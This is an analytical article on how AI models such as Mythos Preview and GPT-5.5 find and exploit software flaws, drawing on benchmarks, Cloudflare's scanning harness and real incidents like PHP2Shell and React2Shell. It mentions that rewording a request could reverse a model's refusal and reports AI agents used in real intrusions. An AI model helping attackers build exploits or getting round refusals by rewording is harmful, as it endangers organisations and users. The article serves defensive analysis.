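In the November report, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, almost exactly the share of valid findings that Anthropic gave for its wider scan in May. But curl counted only 11% as vulnerabilities. Stenberg explained that the project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability, but most of the gap comes from ordinary bugs being reported as vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's count of "actionable findings", which includes risks that attackers can't currently exploit, would probably also be much smaller under curl's rules.

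### Simulated break-ins

Tests with a known right answer avoid this argument about definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, built a simulated company network and asked the model to take it over. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single hacking skill.

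AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the simulated company network in six out of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three out of ten attempts.

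These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model began with access to them, nobody was defending them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

XBOW, which sells automated break-in tests of live websites, tried the model about two months before publishing the results in May. Its benchmark consists of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. The model has 80 actions to find a working exploit. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. Mythos Preview had a smaller lead over GPT-5.5.

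In XBOW's tests, the model was best at reading code, the work Cloudflare gave it, but its results suffered more when it lost access to the running website than when it lost the source code. Many flaws arise from settings, or from the way two safe components fit together, and are hard to see in the code. This conclusion suits XBOW, whose business is testing running websites, and Ziegler openly called it the company's "value proposition". But Cloudflare, which had no such product to promote, reached a similar view when it had a second system look up how each affected service ran.

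XBOW found the model's judgement careful and precise but often too literal. The model tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, and it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. When XBOW asked it whether borderline commands were safe to run on a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, less often than Opus 4.6 (81.2%). Cloudflare's harness relies on agents to reject weak findings, so the model's tendency to reject real flaws could cause the harness to miss them.

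XBOW also had reservations about Mythos Preview's price, which it expected to be five times that of an Opus model. At equal cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks, and letting a cheaper model try for longer was often the better choice.

### Exploits for known flaws

Two academic benchmarks from May give the model a known flaw, rather than having it search for one, and measure what it can do with that flaw. Cloudflare reported that models differed more in how well they did this than in how well they found flaws.

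Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University created *ExploitBench* from 41 past bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs programs in web pages. For each bug, a model received the patch and had 300 turns to build an exploit, with V8's normal defences switched on. The benchmark gives credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. An automatic check grades each step, so a model can't earn credit just by claiming success.

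All eight publicly available models in the test could routinely reach the faulty code and make it crash. Gaining full control was harder. Mythos Preview did it for 18 of the 41 bugs, and GPT-5.5 did it for one, but only inside OpenAI's own agent software. In one case Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying that the model executed it "cleanly and flawlessly".

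Anthropic's figure of 181 working exploits for Firefox counted successful attempts, so a model could score highly by exploiting the same one or two easy bugs repeatedly. *ExploitBench* counts each bug once, and the 18 successes covered several kinds of bug.

The main results of *ExploitGym*, the larger benchmark, came with the target software's usual defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on:

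| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits with defences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |

Ordinary defences stopped most of the exploits, including a larger share of those from weaker models. With the defences in place, Mythos Preview had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5, compared with about a third more without them. GPT-5.5 still did better on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with eight successes to Mythos Preview's three.

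The two leading models also succeeded on different tasks. Mythos Preview alone solved 56, and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26. Cloudflare noticed something similar when it searched for flaws.

Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and ran Mythos Preview's trials itself. For *ExploitBench*, it provided the full transcripts, which Lee and Brumley verified. *ExploitGym* has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the academic researchers designed the experiments. Having co-authors from rival companies would make it hard to publish a result skewed towards one of them, but it would be better still if someone outside Anthropic repeated the trials.

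### Whether the model finds more flaws

On 11 June Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, and Epoch AI had no doubt that the jump in that skill was real.

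According to the review, the version of Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing members received in April was much stronger than an early version. Some people had argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5, which was nearly true of the early version. Mozilla found its 271 flaws with an early version, so that count may understate the ability of the model Cloudflare tested.

Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of both Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in free usage, so organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on searching with older models.

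Epoch AI cited two cases in support of this doubt. One was curl, where it counted four false positives from the model, although one of the four was an ordinary bug. The other was AISLE's experiment, in which small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's own tool had also examined curl before Mythos Preview did.

The usual reply to AISLE's result is that a model that recognises a flaw in a preselected piece of code might raise hundreds of false alarms over a whole repository, all of which someone would have to check. The result is still a good reason to doubt that only Mythos Preview could have found the showcased flaws, though Mythos Preview could be far better than other models at exploiting them.

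Other early doubts were about secrecy. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans in its successes was unclear. This was reasonable in April. The benchmarks have since resolved the complaint for exploitation, where the model worked alone under published conditions, but it remains fair for the searches of real code, including Cloudflare's. Even some people who had warned about the model were unsure. Wiblin had presented a worried video about it days after its announcement, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put himself at "50/50".

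Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it reported fewer false positives and better identified which flaws were serious. Cloudflare's engineers also had the impression that it reported fewer false positives, but the two findings are not fully independent, because Epoch AI used Cloudflare's post as part of its evidence.

### Where the other tests match Cloudflare's

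Other tests support Cloudflare's ranking of the models more strongly than they support its most distinctive observation. Cloudflare reported that other models found many of the same bugs but stopped before exploiting them, and *ExploitBench* shows almost the same pattern. GPT-5.5's results in *ExploitGym* are the main exception.

Cloudflare's engineers were most impressed, however, by the way Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into one serious attack. Neither benchmark tests this directly, because each task starts from a single flaw and measures how far the model can exploit it. AISI's simulations require a long series of steps, but across a network that AISI had deliberately made vulnerable. Mozilla didn't set out to build complete attacks. The closest match comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that is also a member of Project Glasswing. According to Epoch AI, it too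 described the model combining low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits, but like Cloudflare it gave an impression without a count.

The quality of the findings looks weaker in the other tests than in Cloudflare's account. Cloudflare praised Mythos Preview for hedging less than other models, but XBOW, curl and the firms that checked Anthropic's scan all found it overstating problems, by calling a documented limitation a vulnerability or a moderate flaw a serious one. A report that hedges less is quicker to read, but its confidence is useful only if it is justified. Cloudflare's second round of checks therefore seems necessary.

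The refusals Cloudflare reported are harder to match with other results. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, but mentioned none by Mythos Preview, although every task asked for a working exploit. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions in that test, which may have made it less likely to refuse. Cloudflare gave its agents many differently worded tasks on a private company's code. If the wording made the difference, that would fit Cloudflare's complaint that rewording a request could reverse the model's answer.

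## What the test suggests about future attackers

Cloudflare tested AI models on its own systems partly to find flaws and partly to learn what attackers would soon be able to do. In May it concluded that the abilities that had helped its engineers would, in the wrong hands, "accelerate the attack side against every application on the Internet." The same passage advertised Cloudflare's products as protection, so the company had a commercial interest in the warning, though that doesn't make it wrong.

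This inference holds only if attackers can obtain a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, with either no safeguards or safeguards they can bypass. The model must also still be useful to them without much of what Cloudflare gave its agents.

### What an outsider would lack

An outsider would lack the source code for Cloudflare's proprietary software and could do little more than send requests to the live service and study the responses. This may matter less than it seems, because in XBOW's tests Mythos Preview depended less on the source code than on access to the running website, which an outsider normally has. But Cloudflare's agents could fail thousands of times in private, while an outsider's requests to a live site would leave traces.

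An outsider would also lack the wiki, tickets, settings and other internal records that Cloudflare's system searched, and could get them only by breaking in first. But Cloudflare needed those records mainly to decide which of its thousands of findings mattered, and an attacker can skip most of that work. An attacker who needs only one way in doesn't have to merge duplicates, cover the whole codebase or write patches that break nothing else. False positives matter less too, although each one costs money and a failed attempt on a live system may alert the defenders.

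The harness is easier to replace. Cloudflare built its own in about six weeks, and a state agency or a well-organised criminal group could probably do the same. The cost of a search like Cloudflare's is unknown, but an attacker could spend less by searching only the code most exposed to outsiders and stopping at the first usable flaw.

### Why open-source code is the exception

Most of the owner's advantages disappear with open-source code, because anyone can download it. An attacker can copy a library to a private machine and have agents read, compile and attack it with nobody watching. The attacker may then be able to use any flaw they find against every organisation that uses the library. Cloudflare called widely used libraries a "shared surface" for attackers to study.

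Cloudflare also warned against assuming that every bug in a library is dangerous. In the earlier date library example, only one of the three programs that used the library was exposed. An outsider who could read the library but not the programs would have to find out which one by trying them. But if a library is popular, at least one program that uses it is probably exposed, and an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can try them all.

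Cloudflare told companies that if they weren't running such models on their own code, "it is safe to assume someone else is." That assumption is sensible for open-source code but weaker for private code, which an outsider would have to steal first.

### The concerns Cloudflare raised in June

In its 9 June post, Cloudflare began by saying that a model can find a flaw in a public library, work out how to exploit it and write several versions of a proof of concept before defenders have checked every program that uses the library. The engineers worried most about the time between an attacker finding a flaw and defenders learning that it exists.

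Cloudflare was also concerned that a model could write thousands of variations of one exploit and adapt them to a target's defences. It did not think volume alone would get an attacker past a filter, because many of the variations share a pattern, and a rule that catches one will catch the others like it. It was more worried that a model could learn what the filter blocks and keep changing the attack until something got through.

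The remaining concern was how much an attacker could reach with a single stolen password or account, since Cloudflare assumed that some attack would eventually succeed. If the attacker can reach everything, Cloudflare argued, the organisation has a bigger problem than the flaw that let the attacker in.

Cloudflare also said that an attacker with a model still has to study the target, get in, move to other machines, keep access and carry the data out. The model makes these steps faster and lets the attacker try them on more targets. On the open web, it can quickly find easy victims. Against a well-defended system, it has to probe and adapt, and it often produces more detectable activity than a careful human would, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Cloudflare published no measurements to support this last claim. AISI's tests can't confirm it either, because their simulated company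 networks had no defenders.

### How soon comparable models arrived

On 22 May Anthropic warned that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become "dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone in the world". By 1 July Anthropic's own comparable model, Fable 5, was back on general release with safeguards.

In the same month, researchers at Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol to find an exploit chain in WordPress, software that runs many of the world's websites. According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, the chain let a stranger run code on a standard installation of any version released since December 2025. Searchlight Cyber published the chain on 17 July, two months after Cloudflare had highlighted building chains as a particular strength of Mythos Preview. It is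 unclear how much of the work of combining the flaws the researchers did themselves, but the result suggests that finding such a chain no longer required a restricted model.

The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol evidently didn't prevent this kind of research, although the model had completed very few of the advanced security requests on OpenAI's benchmark. A criminal could have asked it to look for the same mistakes.

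On 20 July Johannes Ullrich, of the security training organisation SANS, reported in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that attackers had begun exploiting the WordPress flaws shortly after the announcement. Wiz saw attackers installing hidden programs on vulnerable servers so that they could return later. Neither Ullrich nor Wiz reported that the attackers had used AI. The attackers didn't need to find the flaws themselves, because researchers had already used AI to find them and published the result.

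### Attacks in which AI played a part

A week before Cloudflare's May post, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group built the exploit to get past two-factor login in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, and planned to attack many victims at once.

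The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered their plan. Google told the tool's makers, who fixed the flaw. Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, but the technology site The Next Web reported in *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* that Google had stopped the attack before it started. There is evidence of a working exploit and a plan to use it, but no known victim. The same Google report described state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to research vulnerabilities.

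*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a later report by Google Threat Intelligence Group dated 30 September 2026, examined statistics on published and exploited flaws. It found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover. The change in discovery doesn't reflect attackers' work alone, because searches like Cloudflare's and Mozilla's add to the same statistics.

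On 16 November the group published another report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which said that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that an AI system had turned flaws into working exploits by itself, and that attackers had used those exploits in real attacks. Both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting multi-agent systems to get through the stages of an intrusion faster. Of the evidence published since May, this comes closest to Cloudflare's forecast that attacks would follow the same steps at a faster pace.

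### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest test of these expectations involved PHP, an open-source programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, either of which could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Calif found the first in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz independently found both some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Since two teams found the first flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker could presumably have found it too.

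OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models and no special tools, was more modest. It thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, so an attacker without that knowledge might not have done as well. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, added that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the flaw long before the researchers reported it. They had left it unfixed, as companies do with minor flaws in their backlogs.

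News of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready. Amazon later found attempts to exploit them dating back to 17 October, four days before PHP released the patch. The security firm OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the release, according to its report *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Nobody has established whether the earliest attackers learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently.

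European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and some Japanese banks and airlines did so. Cloudflare (2026) had added rules to its web application firewall before the public announcement. In *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports the attempts that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had seen across its network:

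- thousands in the ten hours before the announcement;
- tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes;
- hundreds of thousands within two hours;
- millions by the following day.

Almost all of the attempted attacks seem to have failed. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

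*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of more than 41 million PHP services on the internet running affected versions, against about one million with the fix. But both PHP flaws are memory errors, which a standard protection on servers makes difficult to exploit. Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in a laboratory, and one specialist called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". The WordPress flaws had been much easier to exploit, probably because they didn't depend on how each server arranged its memory. Ordinary defences had also stopped most of the exploits in *ExploitGym*.

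The attempts also fit Cloudflare's view that volume alone achieves little. OffSeq's decoys recorded attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours of records, using two basic forms of attack. A filter that recognised both forms would have stopped every attempt OffSeq recorded.

Some early reports of success turned out to be wrong or doubtful. The security company Sophos withdrew one, and Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, withdrew its claim that attackers had used the PHP flaws to enter a European government agency. Marcus Hutchins, a security specialist quoted by Greig, thought companies were using "exploitation" to mean both targeted attacks by skilled groups and mass attempts that failed.

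SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that no break-in at a real organisation had been publicly confirmed by the afternoon of 26 October. But one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits also had an unpublished exploit that it said worked on normally configured servers. Jake Knott, of the security firm watchTowr, said the whole industry had spent nearly a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" without producing the feared mass attack. The researchers who built better exploits showed that the obstacles to exploitation were only temporary.

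*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the monitoring company GreyNoise, reports 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October and two confirmed successes, or about one in 100,000 attempts. This rate is a poor measure of the danger from a skilled attacker, because many of the attempts used exploits that could never have worked.

### A targeted attack on firewalls

A skilled attacker had succeeded a few days earlier. The Israeli security company Dream reported that a group it suspected of links to China had broken into two dozen network firewalls, devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) dates most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. Palo Alto Networks, a member of Project Glasswing, made the firewalls and confirmed that attackers had hit a small number of its customers,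 according to *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026).

The attackers combined the PHP flaws with one in the core of Linux to take full control of each device. They started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, narrowed these to 240 in four countries, and broke into about one in ten of those. On most, they left only a way to get back in. They then concentrated on servers that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where they collected passwords and a list of the accounts on its internal network. Dream could not determine how far they got, but thought they probably still had access. Cloudflare had raised the same concern about reach in June, and in this case it arose from only a few successful break-ins.

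In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. By the end of October, no one had reported the mass attack that officials feared. But a group able to tailor an exploit to one product did get in, so the urgent warnings to patch seem justified.

AI's contribution is much less certain. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) sets out Dream's evidence. The attackers had installed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and an AI hacking tool connected to two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 of their scripts also suggested that a model had helped write them. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI, but it doesn't show whether a model built the exploit or only saved skilled people time.

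The European case that Unit 42 partly withdrew raises a similar difficulty. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that Unit 42 no longer claims to know how the attackers got in. Unit 42 did not retract its reports that the attackers reached password data and login secrets within two hours, and that their commands produced output arranged for an AI model to read. If Unit 42 interpreted these observations correctly, an AI agent was doing part of the work inside a government network.

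The same article describes a quieter campaign. The security company CYFIRMA suspects that North Korean operators were slowly testing 216 servers for the PHP flaws from 21 hijacked machines, abandoning each machine as soon as a target blocked it. CYFIRMA reported no break-ins, and the published account mentions no use of AI. Attackers this patient would be hard to detect by looking for the noisy activity that Cloudflare expects from a model.

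## Fixing the flaws, and whether faster patching is enough

Cloudflare's harness attaches a draft patch to every confirmed finding. Somebody still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, then install it on the machines that serve customers. Cloudflare says that by June, reviewing and releasing fixes had replaced finding bugs as the slow part of the work.

Some security teams have responded to models like Mythos Preview by trying to install patches much faster. Cloudflare argues that this will not be enough, and that companies also need defences that protect them before a flaw is patched.

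### Patches that broke something else

When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the bug but quietly broke something other code relied on. Cloudflare did not say how many did this, what they broke or whether customers noticed. It attributed the patches to "the model" in May but to "an AI coding assistant" on 9 June, so Mythos Preview may not have written them.

This could happen in the date library. Suppose a date of more than twenty characters crashes the library, and the model fixes this by rejecting anything longer than ten characters, which is enough for a day, month and year. The fix prevents the crash, but if one of the three programs that use the library also sends the time of day, that program stops working.

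By June Cloudflare had given the job to a separate agent, the Fixer. It takes the patch and the test that came with the finding, rewrites them in the repository's style, and runs the test before and after applying the patch. The test must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. It must then pass on the patched code, or the patch does not work.

If a test fails, or a wider test run shows a regression (something that used to work no longer does), the system blocks the change and asks a person to look. Even when every test passes, a person must review the patch before the Fixer can merge it into the official version of the code.

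The Fixer's automatic check for regressions normally runs only the test for the affected code. It runs the full set only when it can't select a single test. In the date library, the test for long dates would pass while the program that sends the time of day stayed broken. A wider test run or the human reviewer would have to catch the problem. Cloudflare called the Fixer "the youngest and slowest part of the system".

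The reviewer can't assume that a patch is even an improvement, as the backwards patch proposed for curl in November showed.

### From a scan to a repaired system

Cloudflare illustrated the timing with a typical repository of about 30,000 lines:

| Stage | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Search | About 100 findings | 3 to 4 hours |
| Merging duplicates and judging risk | 80 bugs | Up to 3 hours |
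| Drafting fixes | 80 draft fixes | About 5 minutes each, or 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Review and release of serious bugs | About 10 fixes in production | 5 days |
| Review and release of other bugs | About 70 fixes in production | 15 to 20 days |

The automated stages take about 14 hours in total, and the human work that follows takes days or weeks. If the five days for serious fixes start when the drafts are ready, those fixes take more than five days in total to reach customers, and doubling the speed of the models would save about seven hours.

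Cloudflare deliberately delays some patches because it believes releasing 80 at once would break things. It releases the urgent ones first and adds the others gradually.

Human review is also hard to speed up. By June, Cloudflare had sent 7,245 findings to its teams. If each took half an hour to review, the total would be about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. A large company can spread that over many teams, but the engineers on them have other work to do.

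### How much Cloudflare had fixed

In May Cloudflare wrote that it had dealt with every vulnerability from the Mythos Preview work "where action was needed". In June it wrote that its security teams were "systematically processing the reports and applying the necessary fixes".

Both statements can be true, because the harness had moved on to more than twice as many repositories and kept producing findings. The May wording also leaves out any flaw that Cloudflare decided not to fix.

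The June post seems to contradict itself. Cloudflare wrote that the findings did not represent "active, unpatched vulnerabilities in our live production environment", and that its products were already hardened against them. But if teams were still applying fixes, some real flaws were presumably still in live code. Cloudflare's timetable allows up to 20 days to fix minor flaws, and its categories include findings that a realistic attacker could trigger in production. Most likely, Cloudflare had dealt with the most dangerous flaws and was still working through the others.

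Cloudflare could remove the doubt by publishing how many of the 7,245 findings it has fixed, and how long the fixes took.

### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic does publish a count of patched flaws for its search of open-source software. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

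Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the 90 days that maintainers normally have before a flaw is made public still remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. The reports were also adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design the fixes.

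By 2 November the backlog was much larger. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws (12%).

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the November total includes minor flaws. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, and some of those will be false alarms that need no patch. But by November the 90-day period had long since ended for everything reported by 22 May, so it can't explain why any of those flaws were still open.

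Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but every organisation that uses the software must still install that fix to complete the repair.

Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with the reports.

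### The two-hour target

Multiple security teams told Cloudflare that they now aimed to have a patch in production within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare understood the instinct but thought many teams were about to waste time and money trying to patch that fast. If regression tests take a day, a team can meet a two-hour target only by skipping them. In Cloudflare's experience, the bugs that get through without testing tend to be worse than the ones the patch was meant to fix.

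Cloudflare gave no figures for this claim, and it can't be true of every flaw. A patch that crashes a website for an hour does less harm than a flaw that lets anyone run code on the server.

The comparison with Cloudflare's own patches is also imperfect. A team with a two-hour target usually installs a patch that the software's makers have already written and tested. The team still has to check that the patch works with its own systems, but that is a smaller job than reviewing new code from a model. Cloudflare's five days for serious bugs apply to flaws in its own code that, as far as it knows, no attacker has found.

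A more basic weakness is that the two hours begin when the flaw becomes public, so meeting the target gives no protection against an attacker who found the flaw a month earlier, the situation that worried Cloudflare most.

Cloudflare recommended three kinds of defence instead. Companies should put a defence in front of an application to stop attacks from reaching its flaws. They should design the application so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the others. And they should be able to send a fix simultaneously to every place the code runs, without waiting for each team to install it.

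Anthropic put more weight on speed in its advice. It urged software makers to release security fixes as quickly as possible and make updates easy to install, and it urged companies to spend less time testing and deploying them. But it also recommended basic controls such as secure default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs, because they help "without depending on any single patch landing in time". Cloudflare made a similar argument.

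### Deadlines in the United States

The US government has shortened its deadlines too, as Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. On 10 June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the most serious flaws within three calendar days by fixing the affected system, disabling it or taking it off the internet. CISA made the change partly because attackers were using AI.

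The order does not demand the same speed for everything. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, explained that agencies must now set their timetables by risk. A report on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

- whether the affected system faces the internet;
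- whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw;
- whether an attacker could automate the attack;
- whether a successful attack gives partial or complete control.

Depending on the answers, an agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. CISA had usually allowed 14 to 21 days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Agencies have 180 days from the order, until early December, to adopt the new system fully.

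CISA can also set a deadline for a particular emergency. It gave agencies until 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The deadline was eight days after the patch came out.

Being able to disable a system makes a short deadline much more realistic. Cloudflare's quickest known response to a serious flaw came in 2017, when it switched off the main source of the Cloudbleed leak in 47 minutes. Switching off a feature needs far less testing than changing it, but users lose the feature until the repair is ready.

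### How far the positions conflict

CISA's order is compatible with Cloudflare's objection because a three-day deadline allows time for a day of testing. CISA and Cloudflare also agree that severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Cloudflare criticised rules that set the same 30-day deadline for every flaw with a high score, and its harness already checks whether an attacker can reach a flaw on the live system.

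Cloudflare disagrees with the teams that aim to patch within two hours, at least if they apply that target to every patch. It differs from Anthropic mostly in emphasis. Anthropic wants companies to spend less time on testing, while Cloudflare warns against cutting it too far, but neither has said how much testing is enough.

Most organisations patch far too slowly for this to matter. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of recent reports, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon. The median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Even if testing takes a day or two, most of those 43 days must go on something else, so a typical company could patch several times faster without skipping any tests.

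Attackers can strike within hours of a flaw being announced, so a company that meets a three-day patching deadline could still be exposed for three days. Cloudflare's layers of defense are meant to protect the company during that time.

### What the layers do

The outermost layer in Cloudflare's setup is the web application firewall. Engineers write rules for known attacks, and Cloudflare has traditionally aimed to have a rule in place within 12 hours of the first proof of concept. Once deployed, a rule reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds. Cloudflare no longer considers 12 hours good enough, so it also uses a machine learning model that scores every request from 1 to 99 by how closely it resembles past attacks, with lower scores meaning a closer resemblance. The model can catch an attack that no rule describes if it resembles an earlier one.

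A stricter approach is to define what a valid request looks like and reject everything else. A form that accepts only dates of ten characters would protect the date library from overlong dates, even if nobody knew about the memory error. Cloudflare wrote that such a filter removes the advantage of a model that can produce thousands of variations of an attack. That claim is too general, because some attacks use only valid requests. For example, a visitor who changes the account number in a valid request may see another customer's records if the application doesn't check who is asking.

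Other layers limit the damage after an attacker gets in. Cloudflare's internal tools check an employee's identity and permissions at each request, so being on the company network isn't enough to get access. When an engineer released a tool with the wrong settings, only that tool was exposed. Cloudflare said that on an ordinary office network, everything on the same segment would have been exposed. It has since added a control that keeps new tools unreachable until someone sets an access policy.

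Cloudflare accepts that "no architecture catches everything". Two of its own cases give a better idea of where the gaps are.

### React2Shell

React is open-source software for building websites. On 3 December 2025 its developers announced a flaw, soon nicknamed React2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server by sending it a single request. The flaw received the highest possible severity score.

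Cloudflare's partners had warned it about the flaw in advance. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it put a firewall rule in place at 5 p.m. GMT on 2 December, the day before the announcement, and saw no attempts to use the flaw between then and the announcement. This supports its later claim that the rule was protecting customers hours before the official advisory. But the speed depended on the advance warning, which Cloudflare would not have had if an attacker had found the flaw first.

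Attempts began within hours of the announcement. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the rules had matched 582 million requests by 11 December. This total doesn't measure how many break-ins the rules prevented, because scanners repeat the same request across many sites, and several of the most common labels on the requests suggested tools that security teams use to look for weaknesses. The brief gives no number for attacks that got past the rules.

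The protection also had limits:

- It covered only traffic that passed through Cloudflare's firewall.
- Customers on free plans had the rule switched on by default, but those on paid plans had to make sure that they had enabled Cloudflare's managed rules.
- The original rule was not enough. Cloudflare added another to catch attempts to get around it, and Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) announced improved detection on 10 December, eight days after the original rule.
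- The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's contents for inspection, while websites built with Next.js, a popular framework based on React, accept up to a megabyte by default.

Cloudflare told customers from the start to update React, and later wrote that protection on the network "is not a substitute for remediation at the source".

The attempt to raise the inspection limit led to an outage on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers were introducing the larger limit gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off through a different system, which sends changes to every machine within seconds. Turning it off triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for years in the older version of Cloudflare's proxy. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries returned error pages for about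 25 minutes.

The outage hit customers on the older proxy who had the managed rules switched on, so those who had followed Cloudflare's advice about the rules were more likely to lose service. The flaw in React was far more dangerous than 25 minutes of error pages, but Cloudflare could have protected its customers without the outage if it had made the second change gradually too.

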